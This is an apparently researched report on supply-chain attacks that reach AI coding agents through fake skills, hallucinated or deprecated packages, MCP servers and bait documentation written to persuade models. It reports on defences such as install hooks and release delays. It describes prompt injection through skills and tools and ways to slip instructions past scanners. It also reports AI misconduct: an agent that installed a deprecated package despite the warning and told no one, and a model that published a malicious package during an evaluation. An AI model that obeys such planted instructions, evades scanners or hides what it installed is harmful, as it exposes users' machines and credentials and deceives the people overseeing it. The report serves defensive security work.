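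Removing the fake skills from skills.sh also did not delete every copy. Claude Marketplaces and Vibe Index had listed the skills, and Zenity Labs warned that the instructions might remain in other repositories and on users' machines. An agent with an old copy could still open the setup document the next time someone asked it to install Paperclip.

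## Coding agents that choose and install packages themselves

The fake Paperclip skills contained instructions on what to install, but coding agents also install packages that nobody told them to use. If a developer asks for a script that does heavy numerical computation, for example, the agent might choose the NumPy library, write a version number into the manifest (the file that lists a project's dependencies) and run the installation. The developer may not notice that the agent has chosen a supplier.

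A coding agent can take a package's name and version from its model's training data, which ends at a fixed date, and install the package seconds later, before anyone has looked at the registry page. Many developers use the same model, so the same bad choice can recur across thousands of projects. An attacker can use that model too, to find out which packages it recommends.

Human developers also choose the wrong packages. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) reports that an obsolete package called sklearn gets 1.7 million downloads a month from developers who mean scikit-learn. A misspelling of another popular library, tqdm, appears in more than 960 requirements files.

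*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people, using 117,062 dependency changes in GitHub pull requests. When adding or updating a dependency, agents chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases and people in 1.64%. The researchers caution that the two groups may have been doing different work. Their totals suggest this, since people's pull requests added or updated about six dependencies each on average and agents' about one. The vulnerable versions that agents chose were also harder to replace, with 36.8% requiring a major upgrade, which may break existing code, to reach a fixed release, compared with 12.9% for people. This is possibly because agents picked much older releases.

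### Versions recalled from memory

Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested how often agents choose old versions. They wrote 60 tasks that asked for a feature without mentioning a package, and ran each three times with two agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The table covers runs in which the agent declared the expected package, and shows in how many of them the declaration excluded the latest release.

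| Packaging system | Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

GitHub Actions accounts for most of the old versions. Without it, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. The agents did well on npm and PyPI because they usually ran a package manager command that looked up the current release. GitHub Actions has no such command, so both agents wrote version tags from memory, such as v4 for a component that had reached v7. A few of the other old versions were deliberate, for example to keep a project compatible with an old version of Java.

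An old version may contain flaws that attackers already know about, even though it is not malicious. An attacker can also move the GitHub tags to malicious code, as TeamPCP did with Trivy's in March.

### MCPhantom: archived servers that agents still install

Agents also recall MCP servers that their maintainers have abandoned. In November 2026, Glow Labs, part of the security company Glow, published a study of this pattern, which it calls MCPhantom. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* gives the example of a developer who asked an agent to set up a GitHub MCP server. GitHub maintains one, but the agent chose an old reference server from Anthropic. That server's repository is archived and carries a notice that it will receive no more security updates.

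Glow Labs reviewed transcripts of real coding sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98% of them, the agent appeared to have taken the server's name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name. The sessions involved agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

The 98% describes where the server's name came from in sessions where agents chose a deprecated server. Glow Labs excluded sessions in which they chose a maintained one, so the figure does not measure how often agents choose deprecated servers. The researchers also had to infer the name's origin from the transcript, and they had seen no attacker exploit these servers.

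They did find four serious vulnerabilities. The worst is in the server for Puppeteer, a tool that lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the agent start any program on the user's machine, even though the developer approved only web browsing. Glow Labs reported the flaw. The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not fix it, but would consider marking the npm package as deprecated.

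That warning may not help much. In one session, an agent looked up a package on npm, received a notice that the package was deprecated, installed it anyway and did not tell the user.

The deprecated packages have been downloaded from npm more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, or roughly a million times a month, counting repeated installations. npm doesn't let owners withdraw widely used packages, and the old GitHub server was downloaded 185,239 times in one week. Six accounts own that package. If all six can still publish, an attacker who stole one owner's credentials could send a malicious update to everyone whose startup command fetches the newest version.

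### Package names that models invent

Models also suggest packages that have never existed. A command to install one normally fails, so the mistake does little harm until somebody registers the name. USENIX, a computing association, has published an account of how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker asks a model for code, notes any package name missing from the registry, and publishes malware under that name. Later, another user asks the model a similar question, gets the same name, and installs the malware. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

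At the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues reported on 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Of the packages the models suggested, 19.7% were absent from the registries, and 43% of the invented names they retested appeared in every repeat of the same prompt. An attacker needs that consistency, because a name that a model produces only once is hardly worth registering. On average, 5.2% of the packages suggested by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

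Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models. The models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and the best result was no better than the best in 2024. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was in the same range as the others. Smaller models that people run on their own computers may still do worse. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, measured rates of 0 to 10% in such models on routine coding tasks and 40 to 73% on prompts designed to draw out invented names.

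These rates are easy to overstate. In Python, the name a program imports can differ from the package's name. For example, the package opencv-python is imported as cv2. Churilov's earlier versions counted some correct imports as invented, and his corrected rates are about a fifth lower. He also tested models without access to a registry, and an agent that looks packages up might invent fewer.

The five models invented 2,282 package names in total, and all five invented 104 of them. These 104 account for 42% of all mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363), so an attacker who registered a few of them could reach users of several companies' models. But outsiders cannot register all 104, because four belong to a scope that another organisation owns on npm, and PyPI prohibits some names.

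Attackers do not seem to have rushed to register invented names. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for six months, so he could compare them with names he had never published. Someone registered packages under about 1% of the names in each group during that time. The comparison was too small to rule out a modest effect. He did not inspect most of the new packages, but at least one contained malware.

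### react-codeshift: an invented name copied into skills

An invented package name becomes more dangerous when people copy it into instructions. Aikido, a software security company, describes an earlier test in which a researcher named Lanyado uploaded an empty package called huggingface-cli, a name that models kept suggesting. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the mistaken install command into the instructions for one of its own projects.

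Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes a similar case involving agent skills. On 17 October 2025, someone added 47 AI-generated skills to a public GitHub repository, apparently without reviewing them. At least two contained a command to run react-codeshift, a package that did not exist. The name seems to combine two real tools for rewriting code, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

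By January 2026, 237 repositories contained the command. Almost all were direct copies of the original. One person had copied the skill into more than 30 projects, and somebody had translated it into Japanese. The count therefore shows how easily the mistake spread, but it is weak evidence of how many people used the skill. Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, registered the package name on 14 January and published an empty package under it.

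The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which Eriksen attributes to mirrors and security scanners, and 12 over the next five days. He believes the later downloads came from agents following the skills, because downloads of unused packages normally drop to zero. That is plausible, but the counts don't show whether an agent or a curious person downloaded the package. If an attacker had registered the name first, those installations could have run malware.

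The command used npx, and Eriksen expects an agent to accept its download prompt. In *npx Confusion*, he writes that he would have accepted such a prompt himself, as "everyone does".

### PromptMink: documentation that appeals to models

In the PromptMink campaign, attackers published real packages with descriptions meant to persuade developers or their agents to choose them. Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. Pezo works for ReversingLabs, which sells software scanning. He counts 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months, most of them on npm.

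The attackers published a bait package that offered useful cryptocurrency functions and contained no malicious code, but it listed as a dependency a second package that stole passwords and keys. When npm removed one such malicious package on 7 October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and updated the bait to use it, so the bait kept whatever reputation it had built up.

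Each package came with documentation praising how well it did its job. Pezo argues that the attackers wrote it for coding agents looking for a package that fits a task exactly. They could ask a model for recommendations and revise the text until the model chose their package, whereas attackers who target people can rarely test their text this way. The attackers later moved the malware into compiled programs, which a model cannot read as easily as source code.

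On 28 February 2026, the developers of an autonomous cryptocurrency trading agent added one of the bait packages to their project, in a change that listed Claude Opus as a co-author. Anyone who then installed the project also installed the malware, which gave the attackers access to users' wallets. Pezo also cites a bot that wrote on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, that the same package had a function it needed.

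Agents used the bait in both cases, but neither case shows that the documentation persuaded them. A co-author label does not show whether Claude found the package or a person asked for it. Pezo also claims that the campaign deceived agents more successfully than people, but he does not say how many people installed the packages.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the AI model Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI during a misconfigured evaluation. The package ran on 15 systems.

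### Making agents check

Agents could check packages more consistently than people do if their software required it. A developer in a hurry may skip the registry page, but a program can check it every time. Many coding agents support hooks, which can run this check before the agent edits a file or runs a command, and can block the action.

Sharma and colleagues built YUL as a hook of this kind. When an agent tries to write a manifest, YUL looks up each package in its registry. If the package does not exist, or the requested version excludes the latest release, YUL blocks the edit and returns an explanation, and the agent tries again. With YUL, the agent ended on the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs where Opus first chose an old version, and in 52 of 54 such runs for DeepSeek. For GitHub components, YUL also replaced the movable tag with the hash of a specific commit.

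The researchers also asked Claude Code to add a package that did not exist and told it not to look the package up. Claude complied, but YUL blocked the edit. This was a single demonstration, but it illustrates the advantage of a hook over a prompt instruction, which a model can ignore. The agent that installed a deprecated package had done a lookup, but nothing forced it to act on the result.

Bagmar and Saraf tested a hook that checks installation commands. According to Sharma and colleagues, it caught 10 of their 11 attack scenarios, which involved altered setup instructions. Without such a hook, agents were much better at noticing a suspicious package name than an untrustworthy source. The hook checks only commands, so it would miss a version that an agent writes directly into a manifest.

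In 11 runs, DeepSeek treated YUL's corrections as possible prompt injections, usually because YUL had recommended a release newer than DeepSeek's training data. OpenCode presented the correction as a tool error, without identifying YUL as the source. DeepSeek's response was reasonable given that information, since Invariant Labs had used text from a tool to redirect an agent. Claude Code, by contrast, identifies messages from hooks, and its standing instructions tell the model to treat them as coming from the user.

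A hook's usefulness also depends on its rule. YUL prefers the latest release, so on 24 March 2026, while PyPI was offering the malicious versions of LiteLLM, it would have rejected a request for the last clean version and recommended a malicious one. YUL would not have stopped PromptMink either, because the bait package existed and an agent could request its latest release. It also lets commands without a version number pass and doesn't check whether a package is deprecated, so it would probably have allowed the installations that Glow Labs found. It could have blocked react-codeshift from a manifest only until somebody registered the name.

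A hook would have needed information about malware to stop PromptMink. ReversingLabs says its warning about the malicious package was available from the package's release on 7 October 2025, 144 days before the trading agent's developers added the bait package. When Pezo connected ReversingLabs' database to Google's Gemini, the model advised against installing the bait package. A hook could use the same data to block the installation, whether or not the model checked the database.

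## What the cases share, and why review falls behind

The table compares seven attacks with AIR's experiment, which also reached real users.

| Case | Who controlled publication | What changed | Checks in place | Exposure window | Who noticed | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Attacker's own npm account | One line in a new version | None on the publisher's identity | 7 to 8 days | Koi | 1,643 downloads, some of harmless versions |
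| Amazon Q 1.84.0, July 2025 | Outsider with a stolen GitHub token | Packaging script in the source code | Testing, which the code evaded | About 31.5 hours | Unclear | No count for this version |
| ClawHavoc, early 2026 | Attackers' own accounts | Nothing: harmful from the first upload | A GitHub account at least a week old | Up to 3 days for many skills, longer for others | Security firms | 14,285 downloads of 60 of the skills |
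| Cline 2.3.0, February 2026 | Holder of a stolen npm token | An added install script | Maintainer's approval, bypassed | About 8 hours | Unclear | About 4,000 downloads |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | TeamPCP, with a stolen PyPI token | New code in two versions | Release procedure, bypassed | 2 hours 32 minutes | A user whose computer crashed | More than 119,000 downloads |
| AIR's skill, 2026 (experiment) | AIR, which owned the linked page | A web page outside the skill | Maintainers' review and several scanners | Unclear | AIR disclosed it | 26,000 agents, by AIR's count |
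| Fake Paperclip skills, July 2026 | Attacker's own GitHub account | A setup document added to clean skills | AI review and outside audits | 22 days | Zenity Labs | 1.7 million displayed installs, not users |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026 | Attacker with stolen GitHub tokens | The release workflow | Two approvals and signing, both satisfied | About 1 hour 44 minutes | Security firms | About 49,000 downloads |

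In half of these cases the publisher owned the account or page, and in the other half an outsider used stolen credentials. Most rows include a check that failed because it covered something other than the part that changed, or because the attacker bypassed it or used stolen credentials to pass it.

No public account of these cases credits the registry's own review with finding the harmful content first. Where the discoverer is known, it was usually a security firm, and in one case a user whose computer had crashed. The table overrepresents failures of review, though, because a malicious release that a registry blocks at upload rarely makes the news.

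How long a malicious release stays available is, by itself, a poor guide to how many downloads it gets. LiteLLM's March releases had about 70 times as many downloads in two and a half hours as postmark-mcp had in its whole time on npm.

### What each hour of delay costs

A rough estimate of exposure has two parts:

- New installs exposed ≈ installs per hour × hours available
- Added to these are the installed copies that stay in use after removal

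Cline version 2.3.0 had 4,000 downloads in eight hours, or 500 an hour. At that rate, if Cline had noticed and replaced it within four hours, it would have prevented an estimated 2,000 downloads. The actual number prevented might have been larger, because the release came out at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time and the second half of the eight hours covered the American working morning.

This calculation treats the whole window as detection time. For the two LiteLLM attacks, the time before anyone noticed can be separated from the time the registry then took to act:

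| LiteLLM attack | Downloads per minute | Time to detection | Detection to removal or quarantine | Saved by halving detection time | Saved by halving removal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 783 | 79 minutes | 72 minutes | About 31,000 downloads | About 28,000 downloads |
| October | 471 | 6 minutes | 98 minutes | About 1,400 downloads | About 23,000 downloads |

In March, faster detection and faster removal would have helped about equally. By October, security firms noticed so quickly that only a faster response from PyPI could have shortened the delay much. By contrast, almost all the delay with the fake Paperclip skills came before detection.

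Installed copies are better measured in days of use, because most of those machines are already in the count of new installs. Suppose 100 machines ran the malicious postmark-mcp for eight days, and 40 of them kept running it for another 60 days after the registry removed it. That gives 800 machine-days of copied mail before removal and 2,400 after, so three quarters of the exposure would come after removal. A credential stealer may do all its damage in the first minute, in which case the important measure is how long the stolen credentials keep working.

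### Publishing is cheap and review takes skilled time

Publishing a package takes so little effort that attackers can automate it. Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source components, found 454,648 new malicious packages in 2025, or about 1,250 a day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*. Most were not built to steal anything. Sonatype classed 56% as abuse of the registry, such as spam links, and 28% as potentially unwanted, such as empty packages. Reviewers still have to separate the remaining 16%, about 73,000 packages or 200 a day, from the rest.

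Help Net Security's *Open-source malware zeroes in on developer environments* (2026) reports that attackers published batches of packages with shared code and quickly replaced the ones that registries took down. The attacker may need only seconds to publish a replacement, but a reviewer has to examine it and decide again.

Honest developers now produce more code as well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. That increase includes the effects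 of company-wide changes, and the paper's main estimate of the gain from AI is smaller, at 1.46 times.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, because more people were also contributing. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each handled about twice as many pull requests. The company coped mainly by giving more of the work to automated reviewers:

| Share of pull requests | At the start | At the end |
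|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares cover the same periods as the growth in volume, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before (3.1 × 68 ÷ 89), but the number without human review rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11).

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. These results offer some reassurance about ordinary mistakes but little evidence about attacks. Developers reverse a change when they notice a problem, and a line of code that secretly copies email may not cause one they can see.

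The study also looks at code written by colleagues at one company with unusually generous AI budgets. It does not measure how anyone checked outside libraries, MCP servers or skills. Those may well get less attention, because a new version of a dependency, unlike a colleague's pull request, can arrive without anyone being asked to review it.

Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and this share held steady. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators,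 the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, though a project worried about outsiders would presumably want to review their changes more carefully.

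### Approval covers one moment while updates continue

A review can go out of date within days. In a test reported in Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026), James Lagermann of the security firm Corelight examined an MCP server on an administrator's workstation in the company's lab. The settings named one exact release and did not change, but over five weeks the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, a new one every two or three days on average.

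Over five weeks, 23 of the server's 69 packages changed version, including the one that handles cryptography, while the server's own version number stayed the same. A reviewer who had read all 69 on the first day would not have seen the new versions of a third of them. The servers on that workstation also had a good deal of access, making more than 1,600 connections in a week to systems that included the company's firewall.

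Corelight then looked at 35 MCP servers from its lab and two vendors' catalogues. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry at each launch, or at each installation or build. Lagermann said that every administrator he had spoken to used at least one such server, but he did not say how many he had spoken to.

Skills may be less exposed to this problem, but accounts differ. The security firm Noma argues that skills resist changes after approval because they are usually static files that users update by hand, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026). Andrew Nesbitt, who writes about package managers, reports that skills commonly update themselves at the next launch. He says a small update can require a new secret, such as a cloud access key, without prompting the user again, because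 the user approved the skill by name. Both accounts can be true of different agents. Neither manual updates nor prompts would help someone who first installs a skill after its author has altered it, as happened with the fake Paperclip skills.

Permissions can outlast their purpose in the same way. OX Security, which sells software-security tools, tested Claude Code with an older Claude model and a malicious MCP server. The server first requested a harmless file, and the user chose to always allow such requests. It then requested a file of the kind that holds passwords and keys, and received it without the user being asked again. Anthropic replied that the setting had worked as documented, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*.

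Even the owner of an approved server can change. *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article by an OX Security researcher in The Hacker News, reports that 2.3% of 5,095 web addresses used by public MCP servers, or about 117, no longer worked. Six of these were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The buyer would receive requests from every agent still set up to use the old server.

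### Harmful text has no reliable signature

Antivirus engines recognise many malicious files by their hashes. Nesbitt points out that an attacker who rewords an instruction changes the file's hash but keeps the effect. A scanner that uses a language model can look for the meaning instead, but it raises false alarms, as seen on ClawHub, and attackers can evade it too. For example, if the scanner reads only the first part of a long file, they can put the harmful instruction after that point. In one study that Nesbitt cites, most malicious skills altered in this way passed the scan.

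An attacker can also split an instruction into a checklist of ordinary steps, or the attack between two files. The skill's list of requirements might name an ordinary package, while its instructions tell the agent to use that package for something harmful. A scanner that checks the two files separately may find nothing wrong with either.

Warnings about malicious skills are also hard to share. Public databases identify a package by its registry, name and version, so a company's tools can search for it automatically. Nesbitt reports that no skill registry has a standard identifier of this kind. Someone who reads a warning can still search for the skill by hand, but the tools many companies rely on have no identifier to search for.

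Monitoring a running agent solves only part of the problem. When an agent calls an MCP tool, a monitoring program can record what the agent sent and what came back. When an agent uses a skill, according to Noma, the program can record that the agent loaded the instructions and later deleted a file, but whether the instructions caused the deletion is guesswork. A security team may therefore see the damage without learning which skill to remove.

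### Teams add tools outside purchasing and inventory

Companies often review software when an employee asks to buy it. An employee can add a free MCP server or skill in a few minutes without making such a request, so the review may never happen.

Nudge Security sells a product for finding such tools. Among its customers with at least one AI agent, the median organisation had seven, and about 44% had more than ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026). The agents ran on 15 platforms, each with its own settings for a security team to check. Companies that buy this kind of product may not be typical, so the figures are a rough guide to other organisations.

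Many of these agents used the access of the employee who had set them up. An agent that a sales manager builds can reach whatever the manager can, and the company's logs record both the agent's actions and the manager's under the manager's name. Employees often connect outside AI tools by clicking "allow" once, and the connection lasts until someone cancels it. The data then passes between two cloud services without crossing the company's network, so the monitoring tools there can't detect it.

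Local MCP servers can be just as hard to find. Glow Labs, which studied the abandoned servers that coding agents still install, explains in Help Net Security why the usual controls miss them. Monitoring software on the computer treats the installation as routine because a trusted program is downloading a public package. Dependency checkers read the project's manifest, which does not list servers started with npx. The company's software inventory does not register these servers as applications either. A security team that reads a warning about such a server may therefore not know that anyone in the company uses it.

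### Registries have reasons to favour growth

There is little direct evidence of how registries judge their own success, so this cause is partly an inference from how they work. skills.sh ranks skills by installs, and Nesbitt warns that publishers can inflate install counts on some registries with anonymous downloads. A registry that holds every new version for inspection will look slower than a rival that does not, and authors notice the delay at once. Users may notice that review is missing only after an attack.

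Curation does not necessarily mean more review. According to Nesbitt, many curated catalogues are files that list other people's repositories, and their curators read the names and descriptions but not the code. This keeps the work small enough for one person to add hundreds of entries.

ClawHub and PyPI have both invested in security while growing, but ClawHub added its scanners only after the ClawHavoc attack. Tomislav Peričin, chief technology officer of ReversingLabs, told Help Net Security that newer registries should copy the controls of npm and PyPI before they suffer the same abuse, and fund their own security teams. His company sells software scanning, but the advice fits what happened on ClawHub.

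### Nobody clearly owns the check

Glow researcher Nadav Claude Cohen named four parties that could act on the abandoned MCP servers and explained why most of them might not. The companies that make coding agents could refuse to install the servers, but this works only if they all do. The companies that train the models could correct what the models have learned, but he considers that too expensive to be likely. The packages' owners could fix the flaws but have said they will not. That leaves security companies, such as Cohen's employer, which can add a check before an agent installs anything.

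The parties also disagree about who is responsible. In April 2026, OX Security reported what it called a systemic flaw in how MCP starts local servers, and said attackers could use it to run commands on up to 200,000 servers. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* describes the flaw as part of the protocol itself, while Anthropic called the behaviour expected. Anthropic has a point, because software that starts local programs has to run commands, but its answer leaves the developers of each affected project to add their own protection.

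Rostamzadeh and colleagues compared six earlier studies of MCP security and found that none specified who was responsible for enforcing a defence.

Teams sometimes adopt a security policy without confirming that it works. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a May 2026 attack on Nx, a project that makes tools for building software. The project's settings required dependencies to have been released at least seven days before installation. A contributor still installed a malicious dependency that was 77 minutes old, because the project used a version of the package manager pnpm that was too old to support the setting and ignored it. Credentials stolen in the attack contributed to a malicious release of Nx's editor extension a week later.

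### What OX Security counted

In November 2026, OX Security published *Plug and Pray*, an analysis of 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OX could identify a source owner for 70% of MCP servers and 93% of npm packages. It also reported that 67% ran on publisher-controlled infrastructure and that 82% were malicious in their first observed version.

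None of these percentages can safely be applied to all 542,207 components:

| Figure | What it is probably a share of | What the magazine's account leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 93% with a source owner | MCP servers and npm packages, separately | Whether these are all the components examined or only those OX flagged |
| 67% on publishers' infrastructure | MCP servers | The same |
| 82% malicious in the first observed version | Components that OX judged malicious | Whether these are only MCP servers or come from all four groups |

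If the ownership figures cover all the MCP servers and npm packages, a user is more than four times as likely to find no source owner for an MCP server as for an npm package (30% against 7%). If they cover only those flagged as suspicious, they are weaker evidence about the ordinary server a user might install. An identifiable owner also doesn't prove honesty, since the postmark-mcp package named a real Postmark employee as its author.

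The 67% matters because the program a publisher runs on its own machine can differ from the source code it offers for inspection. If the share applies to MCP servers in general, even a careful reading of the code would not establish what most of them run.

OX also found prompt injection or manipulated tool descriptions in 22% of flagged MCP servers, and code that ran at installation or import in 16%. For skills, the figures were 26% and 0%. Skills have no import step, but they can still deliver malware, as ClawHavoc's did by telling people to install it.

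### First versions and updates

The 82% figure weakens the claim that updates are the main route for attacks. If it is right, roughly four in five malicious components in OX's data had no earlier clean version that OX had seen, so comparing versions, which would have exposed postmark-mcp at once, could not have caught them.

The figure is probably too high because it relies on the "first observed version" of each component. OX collected its data between July and October 2026, and a component may have had clean versions before OX first looked. A scanner that first visited the fake Paperclip skills on 12 July would have recorded them as malicious from the start, although they had been clean until the day before. The size of this error depends on how many of the components were new and how early OX saw them.

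The figure also counts components, not the people who installed them. Suppose 82 of 100 malicious components are harmful from the start and have 100 downloads each, for a total of 8,200. The other 18 are updates, and one of them is to a library as popular as LiteLLM. That update alone could bring more than 119,000 downloads, over 14 times as many as the 82 new components together. Only LiteLLM's download number is real, but the example shows how new components can make up most malicious components while updates account for most of the exposure.

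The cases in the table don't show which route affects more people either. Most of them involve an update or a later change, but these are cases that attracted attention, and a hijacked release of a famous library gets more attention than an unknown package that nobody installs. The evidence supports the narrower claim that most malicious components may be harmful from the beginning, while an update to a popular component can reach far more people in a short time.

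### Slow review and absent review

A single review before publication could in principle catch a component that is malicious in its first version. Whether anyone does that review is a separate question from how long it takes.

Review was slow in the October attack on LiteLLM, where most of the delay came after detection. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* reports a longer delay during an outbreak of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through developers' packages. Two malicious npm packages stayed available for 72 hours after the initial infection. More staff, better scanners or faster procedures could shorten delays like these, and the arithmetic above shows how much that would help.

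OX Security submitted a malicious test server to 11 MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it without review, according to its *Breaking News*. Only GitHub's registry blocked it, and the summary does not give the result for the remaining marketplace. An OX researcher claims in The Hacker News that MCP marketplaces have no equivalent of the malware scanner Google was running for Android apps in 2012. GitHub's block contradicts this, but the nine marketplaces that accepted the server support his general point.

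Without review, the hours in the exposure formula have no natural limit, because they depend on when an outsider happens to look. Halving review time would have made no difference in the nine marketplaces that did no review.

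## Which defences would have stopped which attack

Users can refuse to install anything released in the past few days, even if they can't make a marketplace review what it publishes. Cline 2.3.0 and the hijacked LiteLLM releases were available for only hours, so anyone who waited a week before installing new releases would have avoided them without having to recognise the malware.

### Waiting before installing

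A release delay takes effect when a package manager chooses a version. Suppose a project accepts the range `^1.4.2`, and version 1.4.3 came out yesterday. With a seven-day delay, the package manager skips 1.4.3 and installs the newest version that is at least a week old. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists the settings for the main tools, including the Python installers pip and uv.

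| Tool | Setting for seven days | Default |
|---|---|---|
| npm, from 11.10 | `min-release-age=7` | No delay |
| pnpm, from 10.16 | `minimumReleaseAge: 10080` | One day, since version 11 |
| uv, from 0.9.17 | `exclude-newer = "7 days"` | No delay |
| pip, from 26.1 | `--uploaded-prior-to`, with a seven-day duration | No delay |

The delay is set in days in npm but in minutes in pnpm, so a developer who copied the number 7 from npm to pnpm would get a delay of seven minutes. *Mitigating supply chain attacks*, from pnpm's documentation, gives pnpm's default delay as one day, and JFrog's *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours* confirms that npm has no delay until somebody sets one.

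Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's program for proposing dependency updates as pull requests, has by default waited three days after a package's release before proposing a version update (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). The delay does not apply when a developer installs a package by hand.

By two estimates, a week's delay would have avoided between about half and four fifths of past attacks. Nesbitt cites the developer William Woodruff, who examined ten attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week. The blog post *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* estimates that a seven-day delay would have blocked 11 of 21 well-known incidents (52%) and shortened two others.

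Five of the 21 incidents did not involve a malicious package on a registry. Without them, the share that a delay on new versions would have stopped rises to 11 of 16, or 69%. But those 11 include three attacks on GitHub Actions components, among them Trivy's, in which attackers moved existing version tags. A delay does not protect a project that already uses a moved tag. Counting these three as failures lowers the share to 8 of 16.

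GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* supports its three-day default with what appears to be the same review of 21 incidents, so it doesn't add independent evidence. The samples also contain only publicly known attacks. Counting malware that nobody has found yet would lower the share.

A seven-day delay in installing new releases would have protected users from Cline 2.3.0, which was the current version for about eight hours, and from both sets of malicious LiteLLM releases on PyPI. It would not have helped people who fetched LiteLLM's official Docker image in October, because a delay set in pip does not apply to Docker.

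postmark-mcp is a closer call. Its malicious version 1.0.16 came out on 17 September 2025, and the package had left npm by 25 September. With a seven-day delay, a user could not have installed that version until the 24th, but could then have received it for up to a day. A 14-day delay would have avoided it completely.

The Amazon Q extension updated through VS Code, which did not delay automatic extension updates in 2025. The editor now waits two hours before installing them. The compromised version, 1.84.0, was current for about 31.5 hours, so the default delay would barely have helped, although an administrator can set a longer one. VS Code also exempts extensions from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI. Exempting trusted publishers is convenient, but it removes the protection when an outsider tampers with one of their releases, as happened with Amazon Q.

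A delay would have done little against the fake Paperclip skills, which stayed malicious for 22 days. Even if skills.sh had recorded the age of every change, an agent that waited seven days before fetching changes could still have fetched the harmful files during the last 15 days. AIR's linked page and Invariant Labs' second tool description involved no new release, so a package manager would have had no release date to check.

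Few projects chose a delay while it was optional. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. Between July 2025 and April 2026, 135 of them (9%) set a delay. Of the configurations that kept a general delay, 64.3% used seven days. One further repository misspelled the setting, so its delay had no effect. Of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from an automated checking tool. Developers evidently respond to such warnings, which is a good argument for making a delay the default.

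### Who installs first, and who fixes late

Waiting a week to install a new version helps only if someone finds the malware in that time. Paterson (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait rely on others getting hacked first. Brockmeier (2026), in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, reports Woodruff's reply that they rely mainly on security companies, which have a financial reason to find malware quickly. Woodruff also thinks some people will always install new versions at once.

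The cases mostly support Woodruff. Security firms caught LiteLLM's October release within six minutes and also caught the hijacked releases of Microsoft's agent-framework. But the first public warning about LiteLLM in March came from a user whose computer had crashed. If he had waited a week before installing the release, the researchers already looking for TeamPCP's next target would probably still have found the attack in that time.

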